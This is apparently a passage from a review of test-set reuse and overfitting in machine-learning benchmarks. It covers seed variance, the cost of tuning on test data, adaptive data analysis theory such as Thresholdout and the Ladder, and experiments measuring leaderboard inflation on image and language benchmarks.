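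Picard concludes that some seeds are intrinsically better than others, because the spread stayed constant after training had converged. Luck with a fixed set of test images would also produce a constant spread, so this evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. As a rough estimate, if the errors of two runs have a correlation of 0.6, as they do for the DARTS models that Mania and colleagues studied, luck with the particular images would account for about two thirds of the variance between seeds, and the best seed's lead of 0.81 points would shrink to about 0.26 on new images.

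Picard acknowledges limits to the experiment. The CIFAR-10 models were only about as accurate as good models from 2016, and better ones may vary less. Some variation probably remains, though, since the 50 runs in one entry to a contest for fast CIFAR-10 training ranged from 93.7% to 94.5% in accuracy. The ImageNet figures probably understate the variation because all the runs of a given network began from the same pretrained weights.

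Fregonara and colleagues report that BERT's developers made "several random restarts" on the smaller GLUE tasks and kept the model that did best on the development set. Whether this is bad practice depends on which data the final score comes from. *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) recommends tuning the seed like any other hyperparameter, and two of the papers it quotes as good examples chose the seed on a validation set. On ImageNet, where the reported score also comes from the validation images, following this advice would mean tuning the seed on the test data.

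Picard and Bethard also disagree about how to compare models. Picard wants researchers to report the average, standard deviation, minimum and maximum score over many seeds. Bethard objects that varying only the seed produces a narrow range of the models an architecture allows, most of them poorly tuned. Bethard would either compare the best tuned models by scoring them on many random resamples of the test set, or compare architectures by varying all the hyperparameters at once. Picard's figures are a better forecast for someone who plans to retrain a model. Bethard's resampling suits a leaderboard, which ranks finished models, but only if nobody used the leaderboard's data for tuning.

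### Testing several finalists

Li and Talwalkar, for example, chose their final architecture by CIFAR-10 test error. How much a team could gain this way depends on how widely the accuracies of architectures vary. In *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) drew 214 architectures at random from the DARTS search space and trained them all fully on CIFAR-10. The architectures' accuracy averaged 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%.

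The best of eight random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. A team that trained eight random architectures from this space, tested them all and published the best would therefore beat the typical architecture by about 0.33 points without using a search method. This gain is about as large as that of DARTS, a real search method, which beat random architectures on CIFAR-10 by 0.32% when Yang and colleagues averaged eight runs of its search. Part of the team's gain would be a true difference in quality, and the rest would be luck.

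Luck strongly affects how architectures in this space rank because their accuracies are so close. Yang and colleagues trained 32 of them twice with different seeds. An architecture's accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average and by as much as 0.39. About a quarter of all pairs swapped places between the two rounds (Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.48). The researchers conclude that reported accuracy should be averaged over several seeds.

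The same selection can take place across a whole field even if each team tests only one model. Picard estimates that the major computer-vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year, about the number of runs in the seed experiment. Reviewers prefer papers with high scores, so lucky runs have a better chance of publication. Each team also changes its model many times during development, and every change that makes no real difference amounts to trying another seed. Picard believes that many published results are overstated for these reasons. The seed experiment makes this plausible, but it did not examine any published results.

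### Inheriting architectures, settings and recipes

A team that never looks at the test set while tuning may still start from choices that others made by looking at it, because developers often reuse code and settings from earlier projects. MAE's code, for example, lists the DeiT and BEiT code as references. One of its default settings, layer decay, gives the layers near the input smaller learning rates, and a comment in the code credits it to BEiT and to ELECTRA, a language model. If an earlier team chose such a setting by its score on ImageNet's validation images, the next team's score on those images benefits too.

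The practice of evaluating on the validation folder spreads in the same way. Hugging Face's *Scripts*, a page of the timm documentation, explains that timm's training and validation programs evolved from early versions of the PyTorch ImageNet example. Like that example, they use one training folder and one validation folder. Facebook Research's installation instructions for DeiT include timm 0.3.2, and the MAE program stops with an error under any other version. This explains how one convention could reach so many projects, but it doesn't prove that any particular score is too high.

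Training recipes are probably the largest thing architecture searches inherit. Yang and colleagues took eight random architectures from the DARTS space and trained them on CIFAR-10 with ten different recipes. The simplest used 600 epochs and no special techniques. The most elaborate used 1,500 epochs, a wider network, distorted or partly blanked-out training images, connections randomly switched off during training, and an extra classifier partway through the network. Accuracy differed by more than 3 percentage points between these two recipes. The best of the eight search methods tested beat random architectures from its own search space by only 0.69 points when both used the same recipe.

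With the most elaborate recipe, the best of the eight random architectures reached 98.15%, 0.25 points below the best published result at the time. A paper that combined a new search method with this recipe could report a near-record score, and readers might credit the search with a gain that came almost entirely from the recipe. A hand-designed ResNet-50 gave similar results when Yang and colleagues trained it with the same recipes. They recommend training random architectures with the same recipe as the search's winner and reporting both results. This separates the effect of the search from that of the recipe, but it can't show whether earlier researchers developed the recipe using CIFAR-10 test scores.

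Search methods have their own hyperparameters, which can also be inherited. Yang and colleagues ran the eight methods with their developers' published settings, which were mostly tuned on CIFAR-10. They used five image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and three smaller sets of photographs showing sports events, indoor scenes and flowers. The table gives each method's average advantage over random architectures from the same search space, as a percentage of the random architectures' accuracy.

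| Method | Advantage on CIFAR-10 | Smallest advantage on the other four datasets | Largest advantage on the other four datasets | Wins on the other four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 0.74 | −2.48 | −0.66 | 0 |
| PDARTS | 0.52 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 4 |
| NAO | 0.44 | −2.05 | −0.01 | 0 |
| StacNAS | 0.43 | −0.16 | 2.87 | 3 |
| DARTS | 0.32 | −0.13 | 0.25 | 3 |
| MANAS | 0.18 | −0.20 | 1.48 | 3 |
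| ENAS | 0.01 | −3.44 | 0.67 | 3 |
| NSGANET | −0.48 | 0.43 | 2.00 | 4 |

Seven of the eight methods beat random architectures on CIFAR-10, though ENAS barely did. On the other four datasets, the methods beat random architectures in 20 of 32 cases. CNAS had the largest advantage on CIFAR-10 but did worse than random on all four of the others, while NSGANET did the reverse. Yang and colleagues suggest that settings tuned on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to other data. Most of the differences are small, and each average comes from only eight runs, so chance may explain some of the pattern. Even if the explanation is right, settings tuned only on CIFAR-10's validation images would have the same problem, so the table is not evidence that anyone used the test images for tuning.

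### How common test-tuning is

Fregonara and colleagues write that test-tuning is common practice and support this with examples from well-known projects. Even a few such projects can have a large influence because so many others copy their code. But they don't estimate what share of papers tune on the test set, and examples collected to show the practice can't give a rate.

In June 2021, Bethard searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of research papers on language processing, for articles that mention both "random seed" and "neural network". After removing irrelevant results, Bethard sorted the remaining 85 articles, dated 2015 to 2021, by how they used seeds. Twelve chose the best seed as part of model selection, 13 combined models trained with different seeds, and 12 measured how sensitive a model was to its seed. Bethard considers these uses safe. The other 48 used seeds in ways Bethard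 calls risky. Of these, 24 relied on a single fixed seed, and 24 compared models by varying only the seed. The share of risky uses did not clearly decline over the years.

Neither of Bethard's two risky categories is tuning on the test set. A paper that used one fixed seed may have followed a clean protocol, and Bethard mainly faults it for probably understating what the model can do. The 12 papers that selected a seed come closest to test-tuning, but Bethard's categories don't separate those that reported scores on untouched data from any that reported scores on the data used to choose the seed. To measure how often papers tune on the test set, someone would have to take a random sample of papers and check which data guided each paper's choices and which data produced its published score. Neither Bethard nor Fregonara and colleagues did this.

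## What theory says about reusing a test set

If a researcher fixes a list of models before scoring any of them, one test set can score thousands of them with only a modest increase in the scores' error. This guarantee fails once scores influence which models are submitted next, and in the worst case the error grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Several algorithms for releasing scores restore much of the guarantee, but all of them hide some results from the people who submit models.

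### Models fixed in advance

Suppose a researcher chooses k models without looking at the test set, then scores each one on the same n independent test examples. For each model, the probability that its test accuracy differs from its population accuracy by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²), by Hoeffding's inequality.

The union bound extends this to all k models. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, so the chance that any of the k scores is off by more than ε is at most 2k·e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

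ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, all k test scores are within ε = √(ln(2k/δ)/(2n)) of the models' population accuracies, where n is the number of test examples. For 10,000 test images, 1,000 models and δ = 0.05, ε is √(ln(40,000)/20,000) = 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. The margin is 1.4 points for a single model and 3.0 for a million.

These margins are cautious. By the earlier calculation, the best of 1,000 equally good candidates with 95% accuracy scores only about 0.7 points too high on average. The margins are wider because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for models of any accuracy, including 50%, where the standard error is 0.5 points instead of 0.218. The margin also covers errors in both directions for all 1,000 scores at once, however similar the models are.

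Because the error bound for k models scored on n test examples depends on the logarithm of k, k can grow enormously with little increase in error. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proved that, in general, no method of estimating the scores can have an error smaller than the order of √(log k / n), even when the models are fixed in advance. Reporting plain test accuracy is therefore already about as good as possible for a fixed list of models.

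### Combining random guesses

Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to the test score of a model built using earlier scores on the same test set. Blum and Hardt give an extreme example in which a participant climbs a leaderboard without learning anything about the task.

If 10,000 test pictures are labeled 0 or 1 by coin toss, every model has a population accuracy of 50%. A participant who sees only scores proceeds as follows.

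1. Submit 1,000 lists of random guesses. Each list scores about 50%, give or take half a point.
2. Keep the lists that score above 50%. About 500 survive, and on average they score 50.4%.
3. For each picture, take the majority answer among the surviving lists, and submit the result.

The final submission scores about 57.1% on the test set. Each of the 500 surviving lists is right about a given picture with probability 0.504, so the correct answer gets 252 votes on average, 2 more than an even split. The standard deviation of the number of correct votes is about 11, so this lead is 0.18 standard deviations, which gives a 57.1% chance of a correct majority under a normal approximation. The same method is right half the time on new pictures, so the adaptivity gap is 7.1 points.

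The first 1,000 scores are valid estimates of performance, and the union bound applies to them. Only the last submission depends on earlier scores, so a single adaptive step is enough to invalidate the bound's guarantee.

| Random lists submitted | Margin for that many models fixed in advance | Average adaptivity gap of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 points | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 7.1 points |
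| 10,000 | 2.5 points | 21.4 points |

The gap is roughly 0.23 × √(k/n) as long as k is well below n. Ten times as many submissions make it about three times as large, and a test set four times as large cuts it in half. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) proves this scaling and includes a short program for the attack. The program also reverses every answer in the lists that score below chance, so that they become useful votes. This raises the gap for 1,000 lists to about 10 points.

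A counting argument shows that an attack of this kind can't do much better. The participant uses one bit from each score, whether it is above 50%, so 1,000 scores can lead to at most 2^1000 different final submissions. The union bound covers all of them if k is replaced by 2^1000. The logarithm of 2^1000 is proportional to 1,000, and the resulting margin is 18.7 points. Like the attack's gain, this margin grows like √(k/n), where k is again the number of scores, so the attack and the bound differ only by a constant factor.

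Blum and Hardt ran the attack on a simulated competition with 12,000 hidden labels, of which 4,000 determined the public leaderboard. The public score became strongly biased, while the final submission stayed near 50% on the other 8,000 labels. The participant did not need to know which labels determined the public score. The attack works unless scores are rounded more coarsely than about 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, which is too fine to prevent the attack.

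An analyst can overfit held-out data while following what seems to be good practice. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a coin-toss label. The analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then built a classifier in which the 500 strongest voted. It scored over 63% on the held-out set, although its true accuracy was 50%. Checking a finding on held-out data is normally good practice, but using the same data again to score the final classifier caused the error. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation would not have helped, because it would also have used the same data for both steps.

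Real models have properties that make such large gaps unlikely, but the mathematics of the worst case doesn't rely on them.

### The price of answering every question

The theory of adaptive data analysis treats a test score as the answer to a question about the population. Each question asks for the average of some quantity between 0 and 1, such as how often a model is correct, and an analyst may choose each one after seeing the earlier answers. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) compares how many examples are needed to answer k such questions to within α. The requirements below ignore constants and smaller factors.

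| Situation | Examples needed | Effect of 100 times more questions, from 1,000 to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions fixed in advance, plain averages | log(k)/α² | 1.7 times as many examples |
| Adaptive questions, plain averages | k/α² | 100 times as many |
| Adaptive questions, averages with added noise | √k/α² | 10 times as many |

Noise makes each answer a slightly worse description of the test set, but it makes the answers more accurate overall by hiding the small accidental fluctuations that the majority vote exploits. The method relies on differential privacy, a property first developed to protect people whose records are in a database. An algorithm is differentially private if changing any one record barely changes the probabilities of its possible outputs. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) explains that an algorithm whose output hardly depends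 on any single example cannot overfit to the examples. This protection holds whatever the analyst later does with the answers. Bassily and colleagues proved that if the noisy answers are close to the sample averages and the algorithm is sufficiently private, the answers are also close to the population averages.

Steinke and Ullman (2014) proved in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* that no efficient algorithm with n examples can accurately answer on the order of n² adaptive questions. In general, then, an efficient algorithm needs at least about √k examples to answer k questions. In their proof, a hostile analyst who knows the population asks questions whose answers gradually reveal which examples are in the sample, then asks one on which the sample is unrepresentative. The method comes from digital watermarking, where a film company can trace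 leaked copies by giving each customer a slightly different version.

This result assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography also relies on this assumption. A second version by Steinke and Ullman doesn't need it and applies even with unlimited computing power, but it requires each example to have on the order of n² bits. That is about 100 million bits for a test set of 10,000 images, while a CIFAR-10 image has 24,576. The first version also needs examples with many bits, but far fewer.

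Both proofs involve an analyst who wants accurate answers to every question. An organiser who is willing to answer less can do much better.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout, an algorithm for an analyst who has a training set to explore freely and a holdout set that only the algorithm can read. The organiser sets a threshold T, a noise level and a budget B. For each question, such as the accuracy of a new candidate, the algorithm does the following.

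1. It computes the answer on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two answers differ by less than T plus some random noise, it returns the training answer. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. Otherwise, it returns the holdout answer with fresh noise added, and reduces the budget by one.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Most questions therefore reveal almost nothing about the holdout set. With high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance τ of the population value until the analyst has overfitted the training set B times. The holdout size needed for this guarantee grows with the logarithm of the number of questions and roughly with the square root of B. The analyst could ask exponentially many questions relative to the holdout size, as long as B stays well below the square of that size.

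In the coin-toss simulation, Dwork and colleagues set the threshold T to 4 percentage points, and the accuracy Thresholdout reported was off by no more than about that much. In a second simulation, 20 of the attributes carried a weak real signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

Answers can be off by about the threshold T, and the analyst has a limited budget for estimates that miss by more than T. This budget is a serious limit for neural networks. If each candidate network classifies nearly all its training images correctly but only 95% of new ones, the gap will exceed a 4-point threshold, and every candidate will use up part of the budget. The theorem allows a different first estimate in place of the training answer, so an organiser could use a score on a separate validation set, which would usually be much closer to the test score.

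The formal guarantee also requires far more data than ordinary test sets contain. For 1,000 questions, a tolerance of 2 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one overfitted question, the theorem requires about 43 million holdout examples. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in their proof are not meant to be used directly, and their simulations worked with 10,000 examples and much less noise. The theorem shows how the required size grows, but the simulations are better evidence of what happens at practical sizes.

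### The Ladder

A leaderboard needs less than Thresholdout provides, because its organiser only has to know the best score so far. Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm therefore releases a new score only if it beats the best released score by more than a step size η, which the organiser chooses. It rounds the released score to a multiple of η. Otherwise, it repeats the old best score.

If the best score so far is 95.0 and the step is 0.5 points, submissions that score 95.3 and 91 both receive a reported score of 95.0. A submission that scores 95.7 receives 95.5, which becomes the new best.

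Like the argument about 2^1000 patterns, the proof counts possible histories. Scores lie between 0 and 100%, so with a step of 0.5 points the released score can rise at most about 200 times, however many models people submit. The whole history can be described by listing which submissions set a record and the released scores. There are therefore far fewer possible histories than if every submission received a score, and the union bound can cover every model that could arise in any of them. With a smaller step, the released score follows the best model's accuracy more closely, but more records are possible, so the scores reveal more about the test set. With the best step size, the released score differs from the population accuracy of the best model so far by at most the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

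This bound depends on the number of submissions, k, only through a logarithm, even if a participant tries to cheat. But, as with Thresholdout, the guaranteed margin is wide at normal test set sizes. For 10,000 test examples and 1,000 submissions, the theorem's best step size gives a margin of about 16 points with 95% confidence. A million submissions raise it only to about 19 points.

The Ladder did much better than that in Blum and Hardt's simulated attack. Each new record makes the next one less likely, so random lists soon stop beating the record by enough to earn a new score. The participant therefore receives only on the order of log k new scores and has few lists to combine. The final score was too high by no more than one would expect from picking the best of k random lists.

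Blum and Hardt also offer a version of the Ladder that doesn't require choosing a step size. It releases a new score if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the new model and the previous best. This standard error is small when the two models are right and wrong on mostly the same images. For two networks that differ on 2.5% of 10,000 images, as the DARTS networks studied by Mania and colleagues did on average, the improvement would have to exceed about 0.16 points. This version has no proof, because the significance test assumes that the models don't depend on the test set. When Blum and Hardt tried it on 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, it changed only a few places among the top ten. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the trial shows that the Ladder does little harm to a leaderboard with little overfitting,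 but it doesn't show whether the Ladder would correct one with substantial overfitting.

Participants get feedback only when a submission sets a new best score. If it falls short, they don't learn by how much. Experiments with AI agents have used a stricter version that returns a single bit for each submission. The protection assumes that participants don't pool information from several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the test set size needed for an error of ε grows like M/ε³ for a participant with M accounts, ignoring logarithmic factors.

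Hardt later found a way to keep extracting scores from a single account. A participant who already knows the right answers for some easy test examples can answer those wrongly at first and correct a few more with each submission. Each submission then has a chance to beat the record, so the leaderboard keeps releasing scores, which reveal how well the participant's random guesses on the remaining examples are doing. Hardt proved that no leaderboard can have a worst-case error much smaller than n^(−1/3) if the new scores it releases are close to the actual test scores.

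Adding noise gets around this limit. Hardt's Shaky Ladder adds random noise both to the comparison with the record and to each released score, and its error is about n^(−0.4) instead of n^(−1/3). Halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many test examples with the Shaky Ladder, compared with 8 times as many with the original Ladder and 4 times as many for models fixed in advance. In simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n removed most of the benefit of the majority vote. For 10,000 examples, that is 3 points, which is large for a benchmark on which competing models often differ by a few tenths of a point.

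Blum and Hardt also suggest that the Ladder explains why reusing a test set often does little damage in practice. A researcher who ignores a new model's score unless it is well above the previous best is effectively running the Ladder by hand.

### Benchmarks with several criteria

The Ladder works because a single ranking can have only a limited number of clear improvements on the best score. Many current benchmarks, particularly for language models, report scores on several tasks and let users decide how much each task matters. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies what happens when several models can be best at the same time.

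They illustrate the problem with three models and two criteria, where each number is a loss and lower is better.

| Model, in order of submission | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Average with equal weights | All weight on criterion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The second model beats the first by 0.1 when the criteria count equally. The third is no better than the first on that average, but it beats both earlier models by at least 0.3 when only criterion 2 counts. Each submission is the best so far for some user, so a leaderboard that tracks the best model for every user has to reveal something about each submission.

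The number of models that can take the lead in turn, each by a fixed margin under some weighting of the criteria, grows exponentially with the number of criteria, so about log k criteria are enough for each of k submissions to set a record. Allouah and Duchi proved that, for a fixed accuracy and any fixed number of criteria, the test set size needed to track the best score under every weighting grows like log k. With about log k criteria or more, it grows like √k, the same rate as for answering every adaptive question. In between, the extra test data needed grows exponentially with the number of criteria. Most architecture searches on CIFAR-10 compare only test accuracy, and those that trade accuracy against network size have two criteria, so the log k rate applies to them.

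The √k penalty remains even if the leaderboard gives only the name of an approximately best model, without any scores. Restricting how users can weight the criteria does help. If users can rank models by only one criterion at a time, reaching the √k penalty takes on the order of k criteria rather than log k.

Allouah and Duchi also extended the Ladder to this setting. Their Frontier Ladder keeps a model's scores, with added noise, if they improve on the best by a margin under any allowed weighting. Checking only the weighting a user has just requested could miss models that are useful under other weightings. For example, if the first model has losses (0, 1) and the second has (1, 0), the second looks useless to someone who cares only about criterion 1, but it is the best choice for someone who cares only about criterion 2. The required test set size grows with the square root of the maximum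 number of such improvements.

To see whether the problem appears at practical sizes, Allouah and Duchi attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks. They picked two existing models with different strengths and created thousands of routers, each using a random rule to choose which model answers each prompt. Each router stands in for a list of random guesses. After submitting them all, they combined the useful ones by majority vote into a final router and submitted that.

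The attacker received one of two kinds of feedback. With scalar feedback, the attacker saw a router's overall score only if it set a new record, much like the Ladder without a minimum step. Pareto feedback showed the router's score on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. Allouah and Duchi then counted false winners, meaning cases where the final router ranked first among the real models on the reused examples but not on held-out ones. They repeated the attack 250 times for each benchmark, with 2,048 submissions for LiveBench and 32,768 for the others.

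| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused examples | False winners, Pareto feedback | False winners, scalar feedback | Leaderboard error, Pareto | Leaderboard error, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 93.2% | 56.0% | 6.4 points | 3.9 points |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 88.4% | 76.0% | 10.5 points | 7.2 points |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 4.6 points | 2.0 points |
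| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 100% | 61.2% | 11.9 points | 3.5 points |
| Average | | | 95.2% | 48.5% | 8.4 points | 4.1 points |

The leaderboard error is the largest gap during an attack between the published best score and the best score on held-out examples. The table gives its 90th percentile across attacks. The final router did not rank first on the held-out examples in any trial.

The two kinds of feedback differ mostly in how many routers they expose. On HELM Capabilities, the attacker saw the scores of about 1,018 random routers on average with Pareto feedback and about 2 with scalar feedback. With so few routers to combine, the scalar attack is close to the ordinary winner's curse. It still produced a false winner in about half the trials, so a single overall score is not safe when the test set has only a few hundred or a few thousand examples and an attacker can make thousands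 of submissions.

Requiring a minimum improvement reduced the number of false winners but did not eliminate them. When a router had to beat every earlier submission by more than 0.5 points under some weighting, the false-winner rate on HELM Capabilities was 66.8% with Pareto feedback, compared with 8.4% with a single fixed weighting. Much larger margins cut the rate further but also hid real improvements, which made the published scores less accurate.

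These experiments were deliberate attacks. Allouah and Duchi chose the two models so that a perfect router between them would beat every real model on a separate set of calibration examples, and developers don't build language models by voting among random routers. The experiments therefore don't show how often ordinary development produces false winners. Measuring that would require tracing which published comparisons guided later models, then checking on fresh examples whether the gains were real.

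## Controlled experiments that tune on validation data and on test data

To measure the effect of ordinary tuning, as opposed to the worst case of someone trying to fool a leaderboard, researchers run a search, record every candidate's validation and test accuracy, and compare the candidates each would select. On CIFAR-10, choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points. On small language datasets, the increase was often between one and two points. Some searches that used only validation data overtuned so much that the candidate they selected did no better on test data than the one they started with.

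### Choosing twice from the same models

Fregonara and colleagues designed their experiment so that the validation-tuned and test-tuned models differ only in the data used to select them.

1. They pool a benchmark's labelled examples. For CIFAR-10, this means all 60,000 images, including the official test set.
2. They draw a training set from the pool at random with replacement, making as many draws as the pool has examples. Some images come up several times, and about 36.8% never come up.
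3. They split the images that never came up into two halves, a validation set and a test set. For CIFAR-10, each has about 11,040 images.
4. They draw 30 hyperparameter configurations at random, train a model with each, and score all 30 models on both sets.
5. They pick the model with the best validation accuracy and the model with the best test accuracy, and compute the test-tuning gain.

Each architecture went through 30 runs, with a new split, new configurations and new seeds every time. The experiment covered eight architectures on each of five benchmarks, which meant training 36,000 models over about 8,000 GPU-hours. On CIFAR-10, the architectures were image networks such as ResNets, and the search varied the learning rate, weight decay, momentum, number of training steps and seed. On MNIST-1D, a one-dimensional variant of the MNIST handwritten digits, the researchers trained small fully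 connected networks. For the other three benchmarks, all GLUE tasks, they fine-tuned pretrained language models such as BERT. In RTE, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, in MRPC whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical.

| Benchmark | Test examples per run | Average gain | Gains of the eight architectures | Run-to-run standard deviation | Standard error of one test score |
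|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.21 to 0.29 | 0.23 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.62 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 0.76 to 0.97 | 0.90 |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.28 | 0.99 to 1.58 | 1.21 to 1.41 | 1.35 |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.13 | 0.72 to 1.56 | 1.76 to 2.54 | 1.80 |
| RTE | 509 | 1.80 | 1.26 to 2.81 | 1.75 to 2.73 | 2.07 |

All figures after the second column are in percentage points. The gains differ by a factor of 15 between CIFAR-10 and RTE, but most of that difference comes from the size of the test set. On every benchmark, the average gain is between 0.5 and 1 standard errors of a test score. Thirty equally good candidates with independent errors would have produced a gain of 2.04 standard errors, so shared mistakes and real differences between configurations reduced the gain by at least half.

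On CIFAR-10, the gain was zero in 116 of the 240 runs, nearly always because both rules picked the same model. In the remaining runs it averaged about 0.23 points. On MRPC, only 13% of the runs had no gain. The researchers also estimated how much each tuned setting contributed to the gain. The learning rate accounted for 24% to 32% and the seed for 16% to 28%, so the gain did not come mainly from lucky seeds.

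To see how much there was to gain, they also trained models directly on the test images, which reached 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Tuning on test data closed only 1.2% to 2.4% of the gap between the validation-tuned score and the test-trained score there, and at most 9.6% on any benchmark. A search over thirty random configurations has far less access to the test labels than training does.

### How much of the gain is real

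In this experiment, the validation and test sets have the same size and come from the same pool, so neither is better for identifying good models. Models tuned on either set therefore have the same population accuracy on average, and the whole average gain from tuning on the test set is inflation. In other experiments, part of such a gain can be a real improvement.

Fregonara and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 newly collected images in the style of CIFAR-10. The validation-tuned models averaged 86.16% and the test-tuned models 86.12%, so the advantage of test-tuning had disappeared. Choosing directly on CIFAR-10.1 gave 86.55%, about 0.4 points more. That is over three times the gain on the original images, which fits the smaller test set. The standard error at this accuracy is 0.78 points on 2,000 images, also over three times as large as on the original test set.

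For 35 of the 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark, the average gain from tuning on test data was smaller than the run-to-run standard deviation of the validation-tuned scores. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that the inflation is mild. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but run-to-run variation can raise or lower a score and shrinks when researchers average several runs. The gain always raises the score, and averaging does not remove it. Much of the variation in this experiment also comes from drawing new test images for each run. Teams that compare models on CIFAR-10's official test set all use the same images, so part of that noise cancels out, but the gain does not cancel out if only one team tuned on the test set.

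### Rankings when one team or every team tunes on the test set

To measure how tuning on test data affects rankings, Fregonara and colleagues ordered the eight architectures on each benchmark by average accuracy. They first used the test-tuned score for one architecture and validation-tuned scores for the other seven, then used test-tuned scores for all eight.

| Benchmark | Models that move up when only they are test-tuned (of 8) | Neighbouring pairs that swap when all are test-tuned | Pairs in a different order within one run when all are test-tuned (of 28) | Pairs in a different order between two validation-tuned runs (of 28) |
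|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| CoLA | 4 | 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| MRPC | 5 | 1 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| MNIST-1D | 3 | 0 | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| RTE | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 5.2 |

When only one model was tuned on test data, it overtook at least one rival in 18 of the 40 cases. When all models were tuned on test data, the order hardly changed, and the best model on each benchmark stayed the same. The two pairs that swapped had validation-tuned scores only 0.30 and 0.14 points apart, well within the noise. Test-tuning raised all the scores on a benchmark by similar amounts, so the differences between them mostly stayed the same.

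These rankings are averages over 30 runs, and few papers train that many. Within a single run, test-tuning every model changed the order of 1 to 3.6 of the 28 pairs on average, about half as many as changed when the researchers kept to validation-tuning and repeated the run with new data. For a ranking based on one run, chance variation between runs is therefore a bigger concern than test-tuning, provided that every model was test-tuned.

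The CIFAR-10 results are weak evidence on whether test-tuning changes rankings. The eight architectures ranged from 92.3% to 95.4%, and most neighbours were further apart than any gain from test-tuning, so even one-sided test-tuning moved only one of them in the ranking. Many published architecture-search results are much closer together. A 0.12-point advantage would matter among them, since the average difference between DARTS and random architectures is only about 0.3%.

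Fregonara and colleagues conclude that comparing test-tuned models with each other is reasonable if the researchers disclose that they tuned on the test set, but that comparing them with validation-tuned models is unfair. However, every architecture in the experiment had the same number of trials, while published models do not. The search records behind *Winning by Peeking* showed that the gain from tuning on the test set grows with the number of trials, so a team that tries 80 configurations has an advantage over one that tries two, even if both disclose the test-set tuning.

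The main experiment covers only random search with 30 trials. The researchers repeated it for one network on MNIST-1D with 100 trials and 10,000 examples in each set, and the gain was again small compared with the noise. They warn that adaptive methods, such as Bayesian optimization or manual tuning, could produce larger gains. The experiment also leaves out other ways that test results influence published scores, such as keeping the best checkpoint or inheriting settings from earlier projects. It is good evidence that one short random search on a large test set does little damage, but weaker evidence about a benchmark that researchers have tuned on for years.

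### Overtuning in the records of seven tuning studies

Schneider and colleagues used public records from seven large tuning studies to measure overtuning, which is the accuracy a search loses when it replaces its best candidate so far with a worse one. The records contain validation and test scores for many algorithms and datasets. All the searches were random or drew from a fixed grid of configurations.

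Relative overtuning is the overtuning divided by the largest improvement that any best-so-far candidate made over the first candidate. The division is needed because error rates differ between tasks. If the first candidate has an error of 10%, a later best-so-far candidate reaches 8%, and the search ends with one at 8.5%, the search has lost 0.5 of a possible 2 points, and the relative overtuning is 0.25. If the search ends at 10.4% instead, the relative overtuning is 1.2, and the researcher would have done better to keep the first candidate.

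About 60% of the searches that Schneider and colleagues counted showed no overtuning. Relative overtuning was below 0.1 in 70% of the searches and below 1 in 90%. The remaining 10% lost all their progress or ended worse than they began.

These shares exclude about 38.5% of the searches. Schneider and colleagues dropped every search whose improvement on the test data was below 0.001, or 0.1 points of accuracy, because the ratio becomes unstable when the improvement is close to zero. As a share of all searches, the 10% becomes about 6%, and the 60% becomes about 37%. The true share of searches that ended below their starting point could be higher than 6%, because the excluded searches include every one in which the first candidate was the best on the test data, and any replacement in those searches was a loss.

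Errors in the test scores have the opposite effect. The best earlier candidate is the one with the lowest measured test error, and that error is partly due to luck, so the measured overtuning is on average somewhat too large.

Overtuning also varied greatly among the seven studies. FCNet showed almost none. In two others, more than half the counted searches had some overtuning and more than 15% lost all their progress. The overall percentages therefore depend on how many searches each study contributed.

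### What makes overtuning more likely

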